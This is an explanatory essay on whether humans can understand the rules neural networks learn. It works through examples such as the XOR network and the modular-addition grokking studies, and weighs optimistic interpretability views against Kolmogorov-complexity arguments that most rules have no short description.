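# Can people understand the decision rules that neural networks learn?

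## What a learned decision rule is, and two ways it could escape human understanding

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers write a training procedure that sets these numbers, changing them little by little until the function gives good answers on a set of examples, such as the right label for a photograph or the right diagnosis for a set of test results. The trained network's decision rule, which nobody wrote, is the mapping from inputs to outputs, together with the steps by which the network computes it.

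People who depend on these rules often want to understand them. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel describes a case at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its detectors register about 600 million collisions a second, and software permanently discards all but 100 of them. When physicists proposed using neural networks to choose which collisions to keep, some of their colleagues called the change "a nightmare", as nobody could reconstruct the networks' choices. Creel also reports that doctors decline to use diagnostic tools that give no reasons, even when the tools have been shown to reduce error.

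A learned rule could be impossible for people to understand for two reasons. It might have no summary short enough for a person to hold in mind, or it might depend on features (properties of the input that the network detects and uses) that people cannot perceive or conceive of.

### A network small enough to work out by hand

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The function's output is the unit's activation, which the next layer takes as input. The hidden layers are those between the network's input and output.

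Two switches, x₁ and x₂, can each be off (0) or on (1). The task is to answer 1 when exactly one switch is on, and 0 otherwise.

A single unit cannot do this. Suppose it outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0. Both switches off must give no, so b ≤ 0. Both on must give no, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. But each switch on alone must give yes, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding those gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both inequalities. Logicians call the function "exclusive or", and a university textbook chapter, *The XOR Problem*, says this impossibility helped cause a slump in neural network research from about 1969 to 1986.

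Two hidden units are enough to solve it:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h₁ counts the switches that are on, and h₂ becomes active only when both are. A weighted sum of these two new descriptions of the input can then produce the correct output. Another chapter of the same textbook, *Breaking Through*, treats this re-description of the input as the principle behind all of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers). It also notes that in 1969 people could design such weights by hand if they already knew the target function, but nobody had a broadly effective way for a machine to find them.

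Training runs an example through the network, measures the error, works out how the error would change if each weight grew slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the last weight above were −1 instead of −2. The network would then compute "at least one switch is on", and it would be wrong only when both switches are on, because it would output 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0.

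Let the measure of error be half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. The difference here is 1. For a weight into the output, the slope is the difference times the activation that the weight multiplies: 1 × 2 = 2 for h₁'s weight and 1 × 1 = 1 for h₂'s. For a weight into a hidden unit, the slope is the difference times that unit's output weight times the input, which comes to 1 for both of h₁'s weights and −1 for both of h₂'s. The biases get the same slopes as the weights beside them. Subtracting a tenth of each slope gives a new network:

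- h₁ = max(0, 0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.1)
- h₂ = max(0, 1.1x₁ + 1.1x₂ − 0.9)
- output = 0.8h₁ − 1.1h₂

With both switches on, the output is now 0.8 × 1.7 − 1.1 × 1.3 = −0.07, which is nearly right. But with only one on, it is 0.8 × 0.8 − 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.42, where before the step it was exactly 1. Correcting one example has made the output worse for two others, so training repeats over all the examples until the weights work fairly well for every one. In a large network, training adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them.

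### Why having the numbers is not enough

The complete rule of the working switch network fits on one line, with h₁'s weights and bias first, then h₂'s, then the two output weights: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2. A second network, listed in the same order, is 0.4, 0.4, 0, 8, 8, −8, 2.5, −0.25. It gives exactly the same output for every input, because multiplying the incoming weights and bias of one of these units by a positive number and dividing its output weight by that number changes nothing. Someone who has both lists has the whole rule twice, but could easily fail to notice that they describe the same rule, let alone that the rule is "exactly one switch is on". Understanding the rule means knowing that phrase, which lets a person predict the output without doing the arithmetic and recognise a wrong answer on sight.

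The same holds for networks of any size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper on research that tries to explain networks by finding their internal features and causal steps, point out that this situation is odd by the standards of other sciences. Researchers can read every number in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part of the computation at any moment. Biologists don't have that kind of access to a cell. Yet researchers still do not, in general, know how the network does what it does.

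The physicist Steven Weinberg made an older version of this point, which the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2008) quotes in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape". The tape would contain information about the water's temperature and turbulence, but nothing on it would indicate that people should look for these properties.

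### Three things to know about a computation

"Understanding how it works" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about opaque systems comes from confusing these meanings. Creel distinguishes three of them. Her concern is opacity, which means that even a system's skilled makers and users cannot follow or explain how it works. She sets aside secrecy and the difficulty of reading code without training.

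Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out, that is, the high-level rules it uses to turn input into output. Programs produced by genetic programming often lack it. A machine breeds these programs by making them compete on a task, swapping pieces among the fittest and mutating them at random. The winning program works, but its code may be so long and unintuitive that nobody can tell what algorithm it carries out. Programs that people write can lose functional transparency too. Climate models join sub-models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and programmers patch the joins with "kludges", local fixes made only to get the model running, without theoretical motivation. After enough of these fixes, the model may no longer carry out the algorithm described in its documentation.

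Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map the expansion of the universe, implemented the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. Comparing the results exposed previously unknown coding errors. The cosmologists knew what the packages should compute but did not understand how the code did it.

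Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code won't reveal this. Data can also cause problems that the code doesn't show. Some courts use software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending partly from prior arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect that disparity, even though someone reading the code will find nothing wrong with it.

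A person can have some of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The cosmologists knew the function but not the structure, and a balloon team could know both without knowing the run. With deep networks, the case that matters here, people can know the structure without the function. Given the weights and an image, a patient person could compute each unit's response, layer by layer, and arrive at the network's classification. Creel grants that in this sense, at least for smaller networks, one can know how the algorithm is realised in code. But the person would not learn why these numbers add up to a successful classifier, how much each unit contributed, or why another network sorts the same pictures differently. Functional transparency is missing because people don't know the algorithm that training produced, even though they wrote the training algorithm.

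In an earlier book, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel replies that examining a long program this way could take longer than a human life, so slowing it down helps only in principle. Creel also argues that a person who finished might still have no idea how the steps work together to produce the result.

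Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, put a time limit on the exercise. He calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. Creel thinks the time limit is an improvement but that the test is still too weak, at least if one prediction is enough to pass it. A program might have a single easy path that ends immediately in an error message and be impenetrable everywhere else. Requiring a person to trace every path does not fix the test. Four traces cover a rule with two switches, but there are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 dots. To know what a system does across all of those, a person needs a model of its parts and how they interact, which the traces alone do not provide.

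Humphreys's definition of opacity, the one that philosophers cite most, is more demanding and less specific. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. How this applies to a neural network depends on which elements count as relevant. If they are the network's individual multiplications, a printout contains every one of them, and the only obstacle for the reader is how many there are. If they include what the multiplications jointly accomplish, the printout leaves that out. Creel's scheme has the advantage of specifying which knowledge is missing, and she uses it to argue that people should pursue whichever kind they can get.

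Greif stresses in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that Humphreys defines opacity relative to an agent. On this reading, a process is "essentially" opaque to people when they cannot realistically overcome limits such as how much information they can process. This is a weaker claim than saying that understanding the process is logically impossible, so a process could be essentially opaque to people but not to some other kind of mind.

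### Too long, or in the wrong terms

Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of algorithms, traces opacity in machine learning to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and the demands of "human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". The mismatch involves both how much a person can handle (human-scale reasoning) and whether the pieces mean anything to that person (semantic interpretation). Creel, who quotes Burrell, likewise says that the information machines use differs from human reasons in both kind and scale.

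Lipton uses separate terms for the two. Simulatability depends mostly on size. By this measure, he notes, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The switch network above is small enough to follow. Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A decision tree step that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this requirement, but a model whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered does not, however short it is. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of supposedly interpretable models, still uses this distinction to sort them.

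There are two independent hypotheses about why people might be unable to understand a learned rule. The first is that the rule is incompressible, meaning that no description short enough for a person to hold in mind gives the same outputs, even approximately. The second is that the rule's features are alien, so even a short statement of the rule would use terms that people cannot grasp.

A learned rule could escape human understanding by being incompressible, even if its features are all familiar. Suppose we write twenty yes-or-no questions about household objects, such as whether an object is red, is heavier than a shoe, or has a handle. There are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. We toss a coin for each set, record heads or tails, and train a network until it reproduces the whole table. A child could understand every feature the rule uses. But almost certainly no description of the rule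 is much shorter than the table itself, so nobody will ever understand it the way one understands "exactly one switch is on".

A useful network seems unlike a table of coin tosses, because the table offers nothing to generalise from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network does well on new cases by exploiting structure, and that structure is compressibility. That seems right, but it guarantees only that *some* compression is possible. A customs tariff, for example, has plenty of structure and is far shorter than a list of every object that might cross a border, but it still has thousands of entries, too many for anyone to remember.

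A rule can be short and still depend on a feature that people cannot perceive. Suppose everyone in a community sees only in shades of grey. They build a network with a colour camera, and it learns to sort a certain fruit by the rule "ripe if red". When the growers compare a ripe fruit with an unripe one of the same shade of grey, they see no difference.

This second case has a complication that makes the two hypotheses hard to tell apart in practice. The growers could try to write the rule down in their own terms, using size, softness, weight and the number of days since the last rain. They would get a long list that works most of the time, with exceptions, and they might well conclude that the network's rule is a hopeless tangle. How long a rule is depends on the vocabulary available for stating it. Someone who fails to find a short description of a network may therefore have found a rule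 that is long in any terms, or a simple rule in terms that they do not have, and the failure alone does not say which. (A rule could also be both at once: a tariff with thousands of entries, all of them about colour.)

### Unfamiliar features and alien concepts

People can understand a feature that they cannot see. For example, a rule might be "answer yes if the number of bright dots in this image is odd". Nobody can see at a glance whether a photograph has that property, but anyone who can count knows what it is.

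Ayonrinde and Jaburi give definitions that help to distinguish such cases. Let M be the set of concepts that a machine uses and H the set that people understand. If M is entirely inside H, people can immediately understand each of the machine's concepts. Otherwise, the machine uses some concepts outside H, a number of which people may come to understand with good explanations and some effort. The alien concepts, a set A, are those in M but not in H that remain effectively untranslatable into human terms and also make a causal difference to the machine's computation.

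Suppose a network that sorts photographs uses four concepts: edge, wheel, and two that nobody has a word for, p and q. People already have the concepts of edge and wheel. After months of study, researchers work out that p is a particular relation between a surface's texture and the direction of the light, and they teach their students to spot it. The concept p was only unfamiliar, and it is now in H. If no explanation or tool that anyone could devise would let people understand q, then q is alien.

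The growers who see in grey are in the same position as people facing p. They can build a meter that responds to red light, give the property a name, and use it in sentences and experiments. The definition does not settle whether they would then understand redness or only know what the meter reads, because it uses the word "understandable" without making it precise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave that to others.

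H also grows; a thousand years ago it held no concept of electric charge. A list of machine concepts that people lack therefore holds only for a given date, while A is supposed to hold only concepts people could never acquire. Humphreys's two definitions differ in the same way. One covers not knowing the relevant elements at a given time, and the other covers being unable to know them because of what one is. So if people have failed to translate a concept so far, it lies outside H today, but that is much weaker evidence that it belongs in A. Humphreys raised the harder possibility in a footnote, where he asked how far people could understand the "alien categories" of a non-human thinker, but he left the question open.

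Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, as part of a view they call explanatory optimism, that networks have few or no alien concepts that matter to their behaviour. Even if A were empty, that would address only one of the two hypotheses, because the network that memorised the coin tosses uses only concepts that a child has.

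## The view that learned rules can be understood

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give two versions of the optimistic view. The strong principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence that contains implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". The weak principle is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such an intelligence, where "most" could mean, for example, most of the variation in a network's outputs.

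Both principles allow people plenty of time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools, so the fact that nobody can read a rule straight off a list of weights would not refute them. The phrase "explanatory complexity class" is a bigger problem, because nobody has defined it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the idea from the theory of computation, in which any universal computer can simulate any other, and leave the definition to future work. Until someone defines the term, a defender of the principles can dismiss any example of an incomprehensible network by saying that it belongs to a higher class.

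They call both principles conjectures and say they offer no arguments that either is true. They do argue that interpretability research depends on the weak one, and that if it is false, researchers who want to explain networks to people should consider working on something else. But a field can depend on a false assumption, so this dependence is not evidence for the principle. Better support comes from physics, where systems with enormous numbers of parts often obey simple laws, and from a network whose rule researchers have worked out.

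### Many weights, few that matter

The glass of water in Weinberg's example contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, far more parts than any network has. Yet an engineer needs only a few quantities, such as the water's pressure, density and viscosity, to predict how it will flow through a pipe. Physicists get from molecules to such quantities by coarse-graining, which means averaging over fine detail and keeping whatever still makes a difference at the larger scale.

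The renormalisation group is a mathematical procedure for coarse-graining a system repeatedly and tracking what survives. *Certifying Learned Variables* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of science, explains that the procedure separates "relevant" changes to a system, which alter its large-scale behaviour, from "irrelevant" ones, which disappear under coarse-graining. Systems made of different things can have the same large-scale description. For example, a fluid at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable follows the same laws as certain magnets at the temperature where they lose their magnetism.

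Creel's doctoral dissertation, *Opening the Black Box* (2021), applies the analogy to deep learning. People often explain a network's output by highlighting the parts of the input that contributed most to it, such as the pixels around a dog's ears. Creel argues that the highlighting will mislead unless it comes with explanations of why the irrelevant parts of the input don't matter and why the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. A physicist who describes water by its temperature can provide both explanations by showing how the motions of individual molecules average out and why disturbing a few of them makes no difference.

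We can ask the same of a short description of a network's weights. The description "exactly one switch is on" leaves out how the weights differ between the two versions of the switch network. Those differences are irrelevant because they cancel out. The output is also stable. If a switch that is on sends 0.98 instead of 1, the first network outputs 0.98 for one switch and 0.04 for both, which are still easy to read as yes and no.

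*Depth as Successive Coarse-Graining in Plain MLPs* (Dehghani, 2025) goes further and treats each layer of a simple network as a coarse-graining step that keeps the information that matters for the task and discards the rest.

The analogy with physics shows that a large number of weights is weak evidence of a complicated rule, but it doesn't prove that a particular network has a short description. The network that memorised coin tosses has none, and its output may flip when a single answer about the object changes. Physicists have a theory of which details they can ignore, whereas people studying a network usually have to find out case by case. They can also wrongly convince themselves that a relationship is stable. According to *Certifying Learned Variables*, the claim that a relationship holds over a range of conditions is empty unless researchers fix that range independently of the successes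 they use to test the claim.

### A network that adds by turning dials

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 51 comes after 50. It scored each of the 113 possible answers and output the one with the highest score. Based on the dimensions reported in the paper, it had about 226,000 adjustable numbers.

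There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers used 30% of them for training. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest, as expected if it had memorised them. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". By then the network had learned some general rule, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to find out what it was.

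A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network uses something like a set of dials. On the first dial, each number sits 14/113 of a turn past the previous one, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the dial 14 times. The network stores a number n as its two coordinates on the dial, cos(2π × 14n/113) and sin(2π × 14n/113). Plotted against n, each coordinate is a wave with 14 complete cycles, so its frequency, k, is 14. The network has five important dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

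On the first dial, 100 sits at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. Adding the angles gives 210.3 degrees, which is exactly where 37 sits. Whole turns make no difference to a position on a dial, so adding angles takes care of the "modulo 113" automatically. The network has coordinates instead of angles, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the total:

- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
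- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

In this example, the first identity gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, which is the cosine of 210.3 degrees. The network approximates these multiplications using its attention step (which combines information from different positions in the input) and its layer of hidden units.

It then compares the total's position with the position of each candidate answer c. A similar identity turns the two sets of coordinates into cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 if the positions coincide and falls to nearly −1 if they are on opposite sides of the dial. The score for c is the sum of this term over the five dials:

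score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

Here are the scores of three candidate answers to 100 + 50:

| Dial (k) | c = 37 | c = 38 | c = 29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Score | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

For the right answer, a + b − c is 150 − 37 = 113, so every term is the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1. The last column shows why one dial is not enough. The numbers 29 and 37 are eight apart, and eight steps of 14/113 make 112/113 of a turn, so the two numbers almost coincide on the first dial. The dial with k = 35 puts them nearly opposite each other and settles the matter. (In the trained network, each dial's term also has its own multiplier. As long as the multipliers are positive, the right answer still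 wins.)

### How the researchers confirmed it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The rule "add, and subtract 113 if necessary" is behaviourally faithful to this network but misdescribes how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues had to examine its internal computations.

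Waves appear throughout the network. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the stored positions of the numbers make noticeable use of only six, and the later layers use five of those. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency accounts for at least 85% of the variation in activity. The formula for the score, with a fitted multiplier for each dial, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

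A pattern can be present in a network without affecting its output, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while deleting everything except the five reduced its error by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the five dials from the hidden layer's activity, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same score. Replacing the network's scores with those from the formula lowered the error from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.47 × 10⁻⁷. This is strong evidence because it suggests most of what the explanation leaves out is noise.

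Knowing which frequencies to look for also let the researchers detect progress that nobody could have seen from the network's answers. They measured how much the network relied on those frequencies at each stage of training, and found that it began building the dials after about 1,400 passes through the data, long before its accuracy on new pairs improved. The apparently sudden improvement came when weight decay (a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights) removed what remained of the memorised answers.

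### Other networks, other methods

Networks with almost the same design can solve this problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The points halfway between 1 and 5 and halfway between 2 and 4 both lie on the line from the centre to 3. The point halfway between 7 and 11, which also add up to 6 on a clock, lies on the same line extended through the centre to 9. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its halfway point on this line, and every other total has its own line. A network can therefore find the answer just by determining which line is nearest. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

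The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, so the method can't distinguish their totals, 8 and 10. This weakness appears in the formula as an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which shrinks a dial's contribution as the two numbers approach opposite sides. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the methods apart. They fixed one network's attention step so that it treated every position equally, then isolated one dial at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 33% of pairs right with one dial and 91% with three, because numbers opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on another.

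The researchers could also push networks towards the Clock by giving the attention step more influence, or towards the Pizza by making the layers wider. But they explained only a minority of the networks they trained. Among networks that had learned the task perfectly, 34% of those with one layer stored the numbers on clean circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

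McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one more abstract method, which they found in networks with one to four layers. This would support explanatory optimism, because networks that seem to use different rules might not each need their own explanation. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, each hidden unit similarly narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on its dial, and the right answer is the one where the sets overlap.

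McCracken and colleagues also prove a result about how many frequencies are enough, assuming that every unit computes a pure wave and that the frequencies are random. For addition modulo 113, their inequality implies that four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score. For addition modulo one million, twelve are enough. The rule can therefore stay short even as the full table of answers grows from 12,769 entries to a trillion.

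### The part that resisted explanation

In their original account, Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the layer of hidden units but did not explain how the units turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for Pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

The halfway point between two numbers sits at half the angle of their total, so the hidden layer has to double the angle. Each unit has a preferred direction, φ. It is active when the halfway point lies on that side of the dial, and most active when the point lies exactly in that direction. It then raises the scores of answers near the angle 2φ. The units' preferred directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions is much like finding the area under a curve by filling it with narrow rectangles. With infinitely many units, the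 total over a full circle would be

∫ max(0, cos(θ − φ)) cos(γ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(γ − 2θ)

where θ is the angle of the halfway point and γ the angle of the candidate answer. The result is largest when γ = 2θ, which is the doubling that the network needs.

A real network has only 512 units, so the rectangles do not fit perfectly. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the error was between 3% and 5%. They also tried to prove an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running every input, but the limits they could prove ranged from 48% to 70%, depending on the dial. Their explanation therefore described the layer much more accurately than they could prove. It also held for many, but not all, of the 150 other networks they trained.

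They also corrected the Pizza account. The final scores of their main network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, because most units also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This second wave helps exactly where the Pizza method fails, which is when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, then explained why training produces this arrangement in a simpler two-layer network. Each unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until only it remains. Each unit's signal is noisy, but the units' directions are spread so evenly that the noise cancels when the signals are added, much as individual errors do in a majority vote. This shows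 why the exact direction of any one unit hardly matters, which is the kind of explanation Creel asks for.

A rule can be very unlike human reasoning and still be understandable. Nobody would choose to add 100 and 50 by finding their coordinates on five dials and comparing the result with 113 candidates, but a person can follow the method, work through an example on paper and predict which pairs a Pizza network will have trouble with. The researchers who worked out the method already had the mathematics they needed. Waves were an unfamiliar way to do addition, but mathematicians have studied waves like these for two centuries. This case is therefore not evidence about whether people could understand a feature for which they had no mathematics or vocabulary.

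### Does a toy task prove anything?

One objection is that the researchers chose a task with a short rule. They knew before training began that "add modulo 113" completely described the right answers. Nobody has a comparable description of what makes a photograph a picture of a wolf, and one may not exist.

This is a good objection to anyone who concludes from modular addition that image classifiers must also have short rules. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that ordinary training can find a short rule when one exists, even if it is not the one people use. The network had room to memorise its training examples and at first did so, but training then replaced the memorised answers with a compact general method.

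A network can also be hard to explain even when its task is short. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of modular addition to other operations from group theory, such as combining permutations (ways of reordering a list). McCracken and colleagues report that later researchers found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some have no known formula for researchers to look for.

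The most troubling example for optimists is *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, a task that anyone can state in a sentence. Under ARC's strict standard for understanding, an explanation must let someone work out a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, rather than just testing it on examples, and must leave no coincidences unexplained. For a network with 10 weights, ARC's researchers predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. They believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 weights. They failed to understand one with 432 weights. They worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do (one keeps track of the largest number so far), but most of the others are too densely connected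 to analyse in the same way. The researchers knew a good method for the task, because they had built a better network by hand, but they still could not say how the trained network does it.

By ordinary standards, people understand a network with 226,000 weights better than one with 432. This supports the claim that the number of weights is a poor guide to how complicated a rule is, but it also means that small networks can be hard to understand. But the two cases are not strictly comparable, because ARC's test is much more demanding. The loose guarantees that Yip and colleagues obtained suggest that the explanation of modular addition would also do poorly on it.

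Since the original modular addition result in 2023, researchers have moved on to much larger systems, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, to extract features from models with billions of weights. Others have traced chains of cause and effect through large language models. These results answer the objection about toy tasks more directly than any arithmetic result could, because nobody wrote down a short rule for language before training began. But they leave open how much of a model's behaviour the explanations cover. Barez and colleagues still see a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen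 as models grow.

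## The view that learned rules have no short description

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, who study both brains and artificial networks, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. After training, the network's millions of weights hold what it has learned about many kinds of object in many kinds of scene. The code is short because it contains none of this information, so people can understand how such a network learns much more easily than they can understand what it has learned.

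The argument is based on how complicated the world is. A system that recognises dogs must recognise spaniels and greyhounds, wet dogs, dogs behind fences and dogs seen from above. Programmers spent decades trying to write rules for vision by hand, but nobody has found a few principles that cover all these cases. A network that does the job well has learned these details, and an account that leaves them out describes a network that does the job worse. So a faithful account must be about as complicated as the part of the world that the network deals with.

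A network's code and list of weights always give a complete account of it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate how far this account exceeds what a person can read or memorise. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 28 billion bits even after engineers round each weight to 4 bits. Someone reading English at a normal speed, day and night, reads about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take seven years to read. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

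People also attribute networks' opacity to other properties, such as their use of continuous quantities and nonlinear functions. One thought experiment for testing these explanations is to take a model that everyone can follow, such as a small decision tree, add one property, and see whether people can still follow it. They can still follow a rule that uses continuous quantities, such as "admit anyone taller than 1.4 metres and older than 8". They can also follow a nonlinear rule, such as an income tax that charges nothing up to a threshold and a fixed rate on income above it, which has the same shape as the function inside most hidden units. But nobody can follow a tree with a million nested conditions, even if each condition is as simple as the one about height.

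The size of a decision tree prevents people from understanding its rule only if the rule has no shorter description. For example, a tree that reports whether an odd number of 20 switches are on needs 1,048,576 branches, because every branch has to check every switch. Yet the phrase "an odd number of switches are on" describes the rule completely. The pessimistic argument therefore has to be about the shortest possible description of a network, however long the current one is.

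### Most rules have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses it to measure how simple an explanation is. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter added, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the rule.

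A program can also define any term it needs, as long as the definition counts towards the program's length. The community that sees only in grey could not shorten its list of exceptions because it lacked the word "red", but a program that reads the colour camera can define "red" and use it to shorten the list. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on whether a person could understand the terms a program defines, so it is relevant to the hypothesis that learned rules are too long but not to the hypothesis that they use alien concepts.

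A rule that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and answers yes or no must give an answer for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such rules. Each rule has a program slightly longer than 1,024 bits that simply lists its answers. There is one program of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, which makes 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of at most k bits. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ programs are therefore 1,013 bits long or shorter. Each computes at most one rule, so together they cover fewer than one rule in 1,024. More than 99.9% of the rules need at least 1,014 bits, so almost none has a program much shorter than the list of its answers.

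Now allow an explanation to be wrong on a tenth of the inputs, or up to 102 of the 1,024. A single explanation then covers every rule that differs from it in at most 102 places. There are a great many of these, but fewer than 2⁴⁷⁹. Programs of at most 543 bits, of which there are fewer than 2⁵⁴⁴, therefore cover fewer than 2⁵⁴⁴ × 2⁴⁷⁹ = 2¹⁰²³ rules, which is half of the total. So more than half of all rules need at least 544 bits, even with this generous allowance for error. (Only an explanation that may be wrong half the time becomes trivial. One bit is enough for that, because either "always yes" or "always no" is right on at least half of the inputs.)

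Some rules have much shorter descriptions. In the programming language Python, the line "return sum(x) % 2" computes whether an odd number of the inputs are on. It has 17 characters, or 136 bits. The same line works for a thousand inputs, for which a table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

Counting shows that rules with short descriptions are extremely rare, but it doesn't identify them. No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every rule, which is the length of the shortest program for it. Finding a short program for a rule proves that the rule is simple, but researchers who fail to summarise a trained network may just have missed a short description.

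### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

Rao treats an explanation as a second function that stands in for the model, and proves what he calls the complexity gap theorem. If the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's shorter program would also compute the model, so the model's complexity would be no greater than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption.

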